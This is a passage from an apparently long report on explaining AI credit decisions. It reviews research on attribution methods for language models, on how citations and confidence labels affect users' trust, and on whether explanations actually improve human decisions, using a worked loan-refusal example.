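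Other evidence is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate than readable ones. It also reviews a study of public policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that readable models were not generally more explainable. Readable models also differ from one another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 kinds on 216 datasets and found that those designed to use as few rules as possible took significantly longer to train.

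Several philosophers have replied to the claim that an approximate explanation can't be a real one. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* compares explanation methods with idealised models in science, which help people understand their subject despite misdescribing it in some ways. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a similar case for using post-hoc explanations in scientific research, provided researchers test them against evidence. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people can often judge whether a decision was justified without knowing the system's full logic, if the explanation gives the kind of reasons we use to explain human actions and lets them track how the system behaves.

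These replies work better for a scientist, who can discard an idealised model when it fails, than for our applicant, who receives one letter and may rearrange their finances because of it.

A better reply for loans is that Rudin's main argument applies to explanations that use a second model to imitate the first, as LIME does. The lender ran the real model to find that the applicant would have scored 600 without the overdrafts, so that statement, though incomplete, isn't an approximation.

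Rudin's advice is still good for lenders with ordinary tabular data. They should build a readable model first, and use an opaque one only if it predicts repayment clearly better. The advice is harder to follow where the evidence is free text or images, as in much of medicine. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) traces the call for readable models in healthcare partly to research in which explanation methods such as image highlights failed basic checks. Those failures are a good reason to distrust the methods, but they don't guarantee that a readable model will do the task well enough.

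### Applying these methods to a language model

Suppose the language-model assistant makes the recommendation itself again. It has no score, so the lender can instead use the share of repeated runs in which it recommends refusal. In the earlier tests, the assistant recommended refusal in 19 of 20 runs with the original file, 18 with a longer time in the job, and 3 without the overdrafts. If it recommended refusal in 1 of 20 runs with both changes, the Shapley calculation would give the overdrafts 82.5 percentage points and the short time in the job 7.5. Those 7.5 points equal one and a half runs out of 20, so they could be due to chance.

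The number of runs rises quickly with the number of facts. Ten facts have 1,024 combinations, so running each combination 20 times would take 20,480 runs for one applicant. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which defends the fixed-reference version of Shapley values for language models that read financial text, lists the amount of computation as a notable limitation. Researchers usually test only a sample of the combinations. The lender can also score facts that a reader would recognise, such as "overdrawn in five months", instead of every word. *CafGa* (2025) is a tool for grouping words in this way, and it checks the result by removing the groups in order of importance and recording how the prediction changes.

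*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) notes that different methods of computing word-by-word scores also give inconsistent results for the same model and text. It tests whether some methods systematically favour certain words or positions, for example by using meaningless sequences of full stops and commas.

Attribution can also credit the model's own words instead of the loan file. If the assistant writes "The applicant's income is unstable, so I recommend refusal", an attribution method may give most of the credit for "refusal" to the word "unstable". That may be correct, but it doesn't show which part of the loan file led the assistant to write "unstable". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. To explain the recommendation, the lender has to trace it back to the file.

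Despite these problems, attribution can find influences that nobody would think to test. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) gave loan applications to several language models and examined which parts of the text affected their decisions. For the US applications, the loan's identification number, which should be irrelevant, appeared to influence most decisions. A lender that found this should change only the number and run the application again, since the attribution might be wrong. If the recommendation changes, the lender has a fault to fix before it writes any letters.

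*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses attribution to check language models' explanations of their own predictions. It prompts the models to identify which facts raised or lowered an applicant's risk, calculates SHAP values for the same predictions, and treats any conflict between the two as a warning.

Language models are also poor at finding their own counterfactuals. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when asked for a change that would reverse a prediction, leading models nearly always gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they usually proposed one too small to work. An assistant might tell our applicant to avoid overdrafts completely, when two overdrawn months would have been acceptable. The lender can find the limit by running the file with four overdrawn months, then three, then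 two.

Attribution scores cannot replace a search for the changes that would reverse a decision. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked language models to decide whether two records described the same thing and to explain their answers. For some models, changing the features they rated most important would not necessarily reverse the answer.

### Writing the notice

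Once the lender has calculated the reasons, it can use a language model to write them up. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tests language models on both calculating and writing up the reasons for credit decisions. It concludes that they are best used to present reasons from an established method, not to replace that method.

Even then, someone has to check the text. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an example in which a system explains a loan refusal using SHAP values of −0.35 for the credit score, −0.25 for an income of $28,000 and −0.15 for existing debt. The system repeats these figures to the applicant, who has no way to interpret them. It then adds that with an income of around $50,000, the contribution of income might be closer to zero or above, but nothing in the SHAP values supports that figure. The lender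 would have to run the model with the higher income to check it, and should delete any such claim it hasn't tested.

For our scoring model, the notice could read:

> We have refused your application for a loan of 10,000 euros. You scored 520 points, and we approve applications with at least 580. The main reasons are that your account was overdrawn in five of the last six months and that you have been in your job for less than a year. The overdrafts alone would have led us to refuse. Your short time in the job lowered your score but would not have led us to refuse on its own. We based your score only on your bank statements for the last six months and the start date in your employment contract. With two overdrawn months or fewer, you would have scored 600 and we would have approved the loan. With a year in your job and the same overdrafts, you would have scored 560 and we would still have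 refused. Your score is an estimate and may be wrong about you, and we may change our rules before you apply again. You can reply to this letter or call us to correct any of these facts, tell us something else we should know, or ask for a review by a person who did not handle your application.

The notice leaves out the contributions of −70 and −30. The lender used them to decide which reason to put first, but the actual scores are more useful to the applicant. Legal requirements for these notices vary, and a US lender could leave out the line on what would have changed the result.

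| Part of the notice | What the highlighted sentence tells the applicant | What the notice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Nothing beyond the refusal it accompanies | The score, and how far it was from approval |
| Main reasons | That income must be stable, which suggests the new job | That the overdrafts were enough for a refusal and the new job was not |
| Data used | Nothing | Two records that the applicant can check |
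| What would have changed the result | Nothing, though it may suggest waiting longer in the job | That fewer overdrafts would have led to approval and a longer time in the job would not |
| What is uncertain | Nothing | That the score may be wrong and the rules may change |
| How to contest | Nothing | What to send, and the right to ask for a different person |

If the assistant had made the recommendation itself, the lender could not honestly use all of this wording. The lender would have no score to report and could not claim that nothing else in the file mattered. It could report how often the assistant recommended refusal with the overdrafts and without them. In the part about uncertainty, the lender would then have to list the other facts it had tested and admit that the assistant sometimes gives different answers to the same application.

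## What citations do to users' trust

Even a lender that has worked out the real reasons for a refusal may show its loan officer only the recommendation and the highlighted policy sentence. The officer then has to decide how much to rely on that sentence. Experiments suggest that people trust an AI answer slightly more when it has citations, usually without looking at the source. Citations can also help people reject wrong answers, but the evidence for this comes from cases where the sources were real and relevant.

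Stated trust and reliance can move in opposite directions, so an experiment that measures only one of them can't settle the other.

### What people say about cited answers

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers after the answer, and could hover over a number to see a web address. The addresses came from a search for the answer for some participants, and at random from earlier participants' questions for others. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10.

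| Citations shown | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

Both groups with citations reported significantly more trust than the group without, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. The increase was small, roughly 0.4 points on a scale where ratings typically varied by more than 2. Even the valid citations could not have shown where an answer came from, because the software searched Google only after ChatGPT had written the answer.

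The paper's abstract states that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In the main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. In a follow-up test, trust was 7.73 for answers without citations and 7.55 for answers whose random citations participants had checked, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.38). So participants who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than one without citations, although there were too few such cases to rule out a modest difference.

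It is also hard to explain why random citations scored so far below valid ones. Participants could recognise a random citation only by moving the mouse over it, which they did for about one cited answer in ten. Trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to lower the average by 0.27, but these answers averaged only about 0.6 points less than cited answers in general. The groups may have differed by chance. The analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences look more certain than they are.

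Ding and colleagues did not compare trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the extra trust was justified.

### Confidence labels and source icons

A much larger experiment did vary whether the answer was right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were badly wrong, including a starting dose five times too high. The screenshot showed source icons alone, source icons with a sentence about how certain the answer was, a label for high or low confidence, a confidence percentage, or none of these. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the answer was right.

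Before they learned this, source icons and plain confidence labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, by 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings varied). Neither produced significantly more trust than showing nothing. Afterwards, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations.

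The effect vanished once participants knew whether an answer was right, but that is not very reassuring, because a loan officer has to decide before finding out whether the recommendation was sound. How badly participants judged the answers before the reveal should worry a lender more. They rated the accuracy of answers with a low-confidence label at 3.62 out of 5 and those with a high-confidence label at 3.77. The difference between their ratings of correct and incorrect answers was almost exactly the same size.

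Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after the reveal among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than among those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41 points).

Users also disagreed about what confidence meant. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that matched its source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

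The main experiment measured participants' first impressions of a picture. They had not asked the question and could not open a source, so the results are weak evidence of what they would do with a real answer.

### Following right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured reliance directly by counting how often 308 US adults gave the same final answer as an AI called Theta. Each participant answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with supporting details, which the researchers call an explanation, and some came with three real, relevant links.

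| What came with the answer | Followed Theta when it was right | Followed Theta when it was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Adding an explanation made participants more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources instead raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Participants followed right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources, and even then they accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

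Explanations did help when they exposed the error. Three of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, for instance by giving population figures that put Brazil at about half of South America's population. Participants followed 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations.

Whether to show sources alone or sources with an explanation depends partly on how often the AI is right. With Theta right 50% of the time, participants would get 52.6% of answers right with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted to its answers in the same way, they would get 69.2% right with sources alone and 74.2% with both. A lender might still prefer sources alone, because it may care more about the unsound refusals that an officer signs than about overall accuracy.

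A tool called PaperTrail shows that trust can fall while reliance stays the same. It splits an AI answer into separate claims, matches each one with evidence from the source documents, and marks claims that have no support. It also shows what the answer left out. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, compared it with an ordinary interface in which clicking on a sentence brought up the exact source text. The 26 participants were scientists and engineers at NASA, who used each interface to revise an AI-written draft of about 300 words on research papers about Mars exploration. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

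reliance = 1 − (word changes / number of words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Ease of use (average rating) | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

Participants became more sceptical but did not edit more. Over half of them mentioned a lack of time, because the researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One wrote that the time limit had made them rely on the AI more and check less.

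This measure of reliance gives the same score to someone who carefully checks a good draft and leaves it alone as to someone who never reads it. The study also didn't establish whether trust fell more for bad claims than for good ones, so we can't tell whether the lower trust was better justified. The study had only 26 people after excluding 12 others, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in behaviour.

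### How often people check

Two other studies help to show that most people do not look at most sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded what they did with the references. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations and used a language model to classify how users replied.

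| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.77% of cited answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Moving the mouse over a reference, or clicking on it | About 22% and 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |
| Biswas and Lin | Asking for evidence or disputing the answer in the next message | 28.7% of replies to checkable claims |
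| Warren and colleagues, survey of 1,000 US users | Reporting that they verify answers some of the time | 94.7% of people |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked. Only the last row is based on self-reports. It is consistent with the others, since someone who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time. Only 14 of the 1,000 people said they verify every answer.

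Averages also hide large differences in how often people open sources. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. People may also check more when they are being watched. In a smaller study where 16 people talked through their thoughts as they used ChatGPT, the rate of opening sources was 63.8%. Loan officers will probably check sources more often when a vendor watches them use its product in a demonstration than when they use it later at work.

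In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. This is a correlation. Doubt may lead people to check, checking may create doubt, or an answer that looks weak may prompt both. Kim and colleagues similarly found that participants who opened a source rated Theta's justification lower, and they accept that the causation could run in either direction. Neither result is a reason to discourage people from checking.

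In the real conversations Biswas and Lin studied, links did not appear to stop users from questioning responses. Compared with carrying on without objection, users were about 1.7 times as likely to ask for support after a response with a web address, and about 1.9 times as likely to dispute it. But the study was only observational. Sceptical users may be the ones who ask for links, and the records don't show whether anyone clicked on them.

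### Why the results differ

How much citations help users depends largely on the quality of the sources. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, so someone who opened one had a fair chance of finding the right answer, which a random link doesn't offer. Commercial products fall between the two. Ouyang and Narechania scored 1,517 references that the nine chatbots gave in July 2025 on currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and objectivity. ChatGPT averaged 15.48 out of 20, with 9.5 references per answer, while Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 11.65, with 4.0. One researcher did the initial scoring and the companies have updated their products since, so the ranking matters less than the size of the spread. The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with some of the systems whose references scored worst.

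Some answers sound sourced without giving a source. For example, a loan assistant might write "according to our lending policy" without showing the passage. Biswas and Lin found phrases that appeal to an outside authority, such as research or experts, in 31.9% of responses to which users gave a relevant reply, but web addresses in only 1.33%. Their software sometimes mistook other wording for an appeal to authority, but after allowing for this, they still estimate that such phrases were 10 to 20 times as common as web addresses. The saved records may also have lost some links.

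A good source also helps only if the user reads it. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so reading may not explain the whole difference. Participants still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time after opening a relevant source, so opening a source is poor evidence that someone has checked the answer.

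The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. When Theta's answers were wrong, adding sources raised participants' ratings of how well Theta had justified itself from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, but made participants less likely to accept the answer. Researchers who looked only at the ratings would have had evidence suggesting that sources mislead people, while those who looked only at the final answers would have missed that sources made bad answers look better. Trust also has several parts, which a single slider like the one Ding and colleagues used can't separate. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment that compared AI answers with and without references, instead asked people how much they agreed with statements about five elements of trust.

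None of these experiments involved a decision about a person, which limits what a lender can learn from them. Theta's sources could show that its answers were wrong, as a page with South America's population figures does for the answer about Brazil. The sentence "Applicants must have stable income" can't show that a refusal was wrong, because it contains nothing about the applicant. The drop in reliance on wrong answers may therefore not extend to the loan, though the small rise in trust might.

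### How to show a source passage

For the loan officer, the most useful change is to put an excerpt next to each claim instead of a bare link. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts because they could see which words supported which claim without searching a whole page. The students hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, which suggests that people will look at a source if it takes almost no effort. Neither finding proves that excerpts make people rely less on wrong answers. The ordinary interface in the PaperTrail study already showed the exact source text, and its users still kept most of the draft.

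The excerpts should include facts about the applicant as well as rules. If the assistant recommends refusal because of unstable income, the officer needs to see the policy sentence, the start date in the employment contract and the negative balances in the bank statements. If no document supports the inference from negative balances to unstable income, the screen should mark it as unsupported. PaperTrail marks unsupported claims, but its users found the display cluttered, so a lender could show only the two or three claims on which the recommendation depends and keep the rest behind a button.

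One citation raised trust about as much as five, so a long list adds little trust and gives the officer more to read. Before the officer sees the citations, the lender should remove passages that do not support the claims they are cited for, and delete any appeal to policy or research that comes without a passage. It also has to give officers enough time to read what remains.

If the product also adds supporting details, Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the details, because a convincing explanation may make people less likely to open the sources. A confidence label should state what it refers to, such as how often similar recommendations were right. If the lender has no such figure, it should omit the label, because people gave higher ratings to answers marked as confident even when the answers were wrong.

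Finally, the screen should tell the officer what the passage is for. One participant in the study where people talked through their thoughts said they "would think of the citation itself as an explanation" because it implied that the information came from that source. The lender could prevent this misunderstanding with a short note beside the policy sentence:

> This is the policy rule to compare with the file. It may not be the reason the assistant recommended refusal.

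## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Suppose the lender replaces the policy sentence on the loan officer's screen with the reasons it has computed. The officer sees a recommendation to refuse and the five overdrawn months that led to it. This explanation is faithful, and the officer can check it against the bank statements, so one would expect the officer to make better decisions than with the recommendation alone.

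In experiments, people who see an explanation with a recommendation decide only very slightly better on average than people who see the recommendation alone. In the experiments with the fewest flaws, the difference could easily be due to chance. Explanations often make people more likely to follow a recommendation, but that helps only when the recommendation is right.

### The experiment that unsettled the field

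Before 2021, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate on its own than people were, with or without its help. Participants would have done best by accepting every recommendation, so anything that made them accept more would have looked like better judgement.

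For example, suppose an assistant makes recommendations on 100 loan applications and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the loan officer follows 80% of both the right and the wrong recommendations. Adding explanations raises both rates to 90%.

| What the officer does | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Right decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 80%, without explanations | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |
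| Follows 90%, with explanations | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| Follows everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |

With explanations, the officer makes six more correct decisions but is no better at spotting bad recommendations, and signs two more of them. An officer who signed every recommendation without opening the files would make the most correct decisions.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation of that answer, or explanations of the two most likely answers. In an adaptive version, the second explanation appeared only when the AI was unsure. The AI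 produced some explanations, and human experts wrote others.

Participants benefited from working with the AI, but adding explanations did not increase that benefit. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Explanations written by experts did not help either, so the poor quality of AI-written explanations can't be the only reason they failed to help. However, the comparison group saw the AI's confidence, and explanations might help more when users see no confidence score.

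### What the pooled experiments show

One experiment can mislead, so researchers combine many in a meta-analysis. Because the tasks differ, they express each result as a standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of individual scores

The early study *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 comparisons between people who received AI recommendations with explanations and people who received the recommendations alone. The average standardized mean difference was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the study could not rule out that explanations had no effect. It also estimated that the true effect in another experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, which means explanations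 might do a lot of good or a lot of harm depending on the setting.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) drew on three times as many articles. In every experiment, participants chose between two answers, one of which was correct.

| Comparison | Participants | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation, against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
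| Recommendation and explanation, against recommendation alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.09 means that the average person with an explanation does better than about 54% of people without one (50% would mean no difference). Most of the benefit comes from the recommendation, so a vendor who compares users of its "explainable" product with people who have no AI is mainly measuring the value of the recommendations.

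Even 0.09 is probably too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had randomly assigned participants to groups and whether they might have reported results selectively. The SMD was 0.05 for low-risk studies, which was not statistically significant, 0.11 for studies with some concerns, and 0.28 for high-risk studies. Only four studies had a high risk, but without them the overall SMD fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

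Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation either. The SMD was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These experiments tested people making decisions, not people affected by them, so the result for counterfactuals does not make them a poor choice for refusal letters.

Whether an explanation helps may depend more on how well it fits the task than on its type. Haag cites an experiment in which people classified medical images better, and with less mental effort, when they saw why the AI had chosen an answer than when they saw how the whole model worked. In an investment task, though, the same kind of explanation changed how much weight people gave to each piece of information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

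These averages measure only accuracy, not how long people took, and they combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. An explanation that helped officers catch a few serious mistakes but slowed or confused them in other cases could have an average effect near zero.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) set a higher standard by comparing people working with an AI against whichever was better alone. Across 370 comparisons from 74 papers, the combination did worse by an average of 0.23 on a similar scale. The combination tended to do better than both when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence scores accounted for the differences between studies.

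### Whether feedback changes the result

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that participants in the typical study made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

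They suspected that the lack of feedback explained the disappointing results. People can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong recommendations only if they find out whether the recommendations were right. Their re-analysis used the same standard as Vaccaro and colleagues, so a positive number means that people and AI together did better than either alone.

| Condition | Comparisons | Average difference | 95% credible interval |
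|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

The pattern is tentative. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero, so the true effect could be zero or even slightly harmful. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for several known differences. They also compared the person and AI together with whichever did better alone, not with people who had the same feedback and a bare recommendation. The result therefore does not establish that adding an explanation would help a person who already gets feedback.

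Feedback is also hard to provide for loans, because borrowers take years to repay and the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Berger and colleagues accept that slow or noisy feedback teaches people less. The lender could let officers practise on old loans whose outcome it knows, and reveal the result after each one. But it approved all of those loans, so officers would get little practice with applicants who should clearly be refused. Hospitals can often give feedback sooner, because a later test may confirm or rule out a diagnosis within days.

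### Clinicians with a biased model

Regulators often expect professionals to catch an AI's mistakes, and explanations are supposed to make that easier. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in JAMA. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient's respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

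The clinicians first worked without AI and got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. They then saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. One bias was to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see a heat map of the X-ray areas that had influenced the prediction.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy with the standard model | Change in accuracy with the biased model |
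|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +2.9 percentage points | −11.3 percentage points |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, but this could be chance, since the confidence interval for the improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The trial used written cases, while a clinician at a bedside has other information and more at stake. It also tested only one kind of explanation. The result is still a serious problem for any hospital that relies on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model.

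### Screening proposals with written reasons

The explanations in the JAMA trial were images, but organisations that use language models are more likely to show staff a paragraph of reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such paragraphs on 228 people screening 48 real proposals submitted to MIT Solve, a programme that supports projects with a social purpose. According to Harvard D3, a research institute, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were members of the programme's wider community.

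Some screeners worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those without it, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding the rationale made screeners even more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions. An earlier paper on the experiment, Lane's *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports similar effects for experts and non-experts.

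The findings differ somewhat between versions. In the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. In a later version, described by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales also led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have passed. In both versions, the rationales made people more compliant without making them more accurate.

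This experiment resembles the loan case more closely than most. An organisation usually doesn't find out that it wrongly rejected a proposal, just as it usually doesn't find out that it wrongly refused an applicant. The rationales also resemble the assistant's stated reasons, because a language model wrote them. The experiment can't show how the screeners would have responded to reasons that someone had tested.

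A false explanation can do damage even when the recommendation is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) gave people correct advice with incorrect explanations. Participants picked up the false reasoning and later did worse when they worked without the AI. A loan officer could learn from unfaithful explanations that a new job is a strong reason to refuse a loan, and then apply that reasoning to files they handle without the assistant. An experiment that only measures decisions made with the AI's help would miss this effect.

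### Four accounts of why explanations fail

Researchers disagree about why explanations do so little. Their accounts can all be partly true, but each suggests a different remedy.

| Possible reason for the failure | What should help if the account is right |
|---|---|
| People don't think about the explanation | Making them think before they accept the recommendation |
| Checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth | Quicker ways to check, or more to gain from checking |
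| The explanation gives no way to tell whether the answer is right | Evidence that bears directly on the answer |
| People take the explanation as a sign that the AI is competent | Plainer presentation and specific warnings |

### People may not think about the explanation

Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021) starts from the psychological theory that people think in two ways, quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately. Most of the time they think quickly. Someone thinking quickly doesn't check whether an explanation is sound, and may accept an AI's recommendation simply because it comes with one.

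Some people avoid explanations altogether. Harvard D3 describes a working paper by the economist Alex Chan on this avoidance, and warns that organisations could offer explanations that nobody uses.

The screening experiment offers some support for this account. Lane and colleagues tracked the screeners' mouse movements and found that those who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for rejection overrode it more often, particularly when they had the written rationales. But this is a correlation, and screeners may have examined a recommendation more closely because they already doubted it.

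*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested explanations on people who were deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a hospital's shift plan. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the explanations, but while doing so they looked less at the shift plan, which they needed to judge. Several participants said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, yet the explanations changed neither how many suggestions people accepted nor how confident they were in their decisions.

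So people can pay attention to an explanation and still not examine the case itself. For example, a loan officer can carefully read "overdrawn in five of the last six months" without opening the bank statements to check it.

### Checking may cost too much

On another view, people ignore explanations for a sensible reason. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos interprets an earlier reading comprehension experiment this way. Participants could check the AI's answer by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, so people unsurprisingly accepted the answer without doing either.

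Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the way out of a maze with an AI's help. They varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money a correct answer earned. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the maze was hard, because following a marked path was much quicker than finding one. They did not reduce it in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned more money.

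This is better evidence than the mouse-tracking, because the researchers changed how much effort checking took and overreliance changed with it. It also gives the lender another reason to show the negative balances beside the explanation. And it is a reason to look at what officers gain from checking, since an officer with a target of 60 files a day has a strong reason to accept every recommendation.

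*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations often made systems more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate. Putting more effort into verification made people less likely to follow bad recommendations. The review warns that both very technical and very simple explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Shortening an explanation is therefore not enough, because people also need to be able to use it to check the recommendation.

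### The explanation may not allow a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) mainly attributes the problem to what explanations contain. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They argue that most explanations in earlier experiments did not do this, and that for many tasks no explanation could.

The maze is an exception because anyone can check the AI's answer by tracing the marked path to see whether it crosses a wall, without knowing how the AI found the path. A heat map on an X-ray may show that the lower left lung influenced the model's output, but a clinician still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia.

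This account explains why even a faithful explanation can fail to improve decisions. An explanation of a loan refusal allows some checks and not others:

- The officer can check whether the account really was overdrawn in five months.
- The officer can check whether the lender's policy allows it to count overdrafts.
- The officer can't check whether this applicant would have failed to repay.

The officer can therefore use the explanation to find a data error or a forbidden reason, but can learn little from it about whether the model gives overdrafts the right weight. The officer couldn't settle that from one file even with unlimited time and effort, so this account differs from the one based on the time and effort that checking takes.

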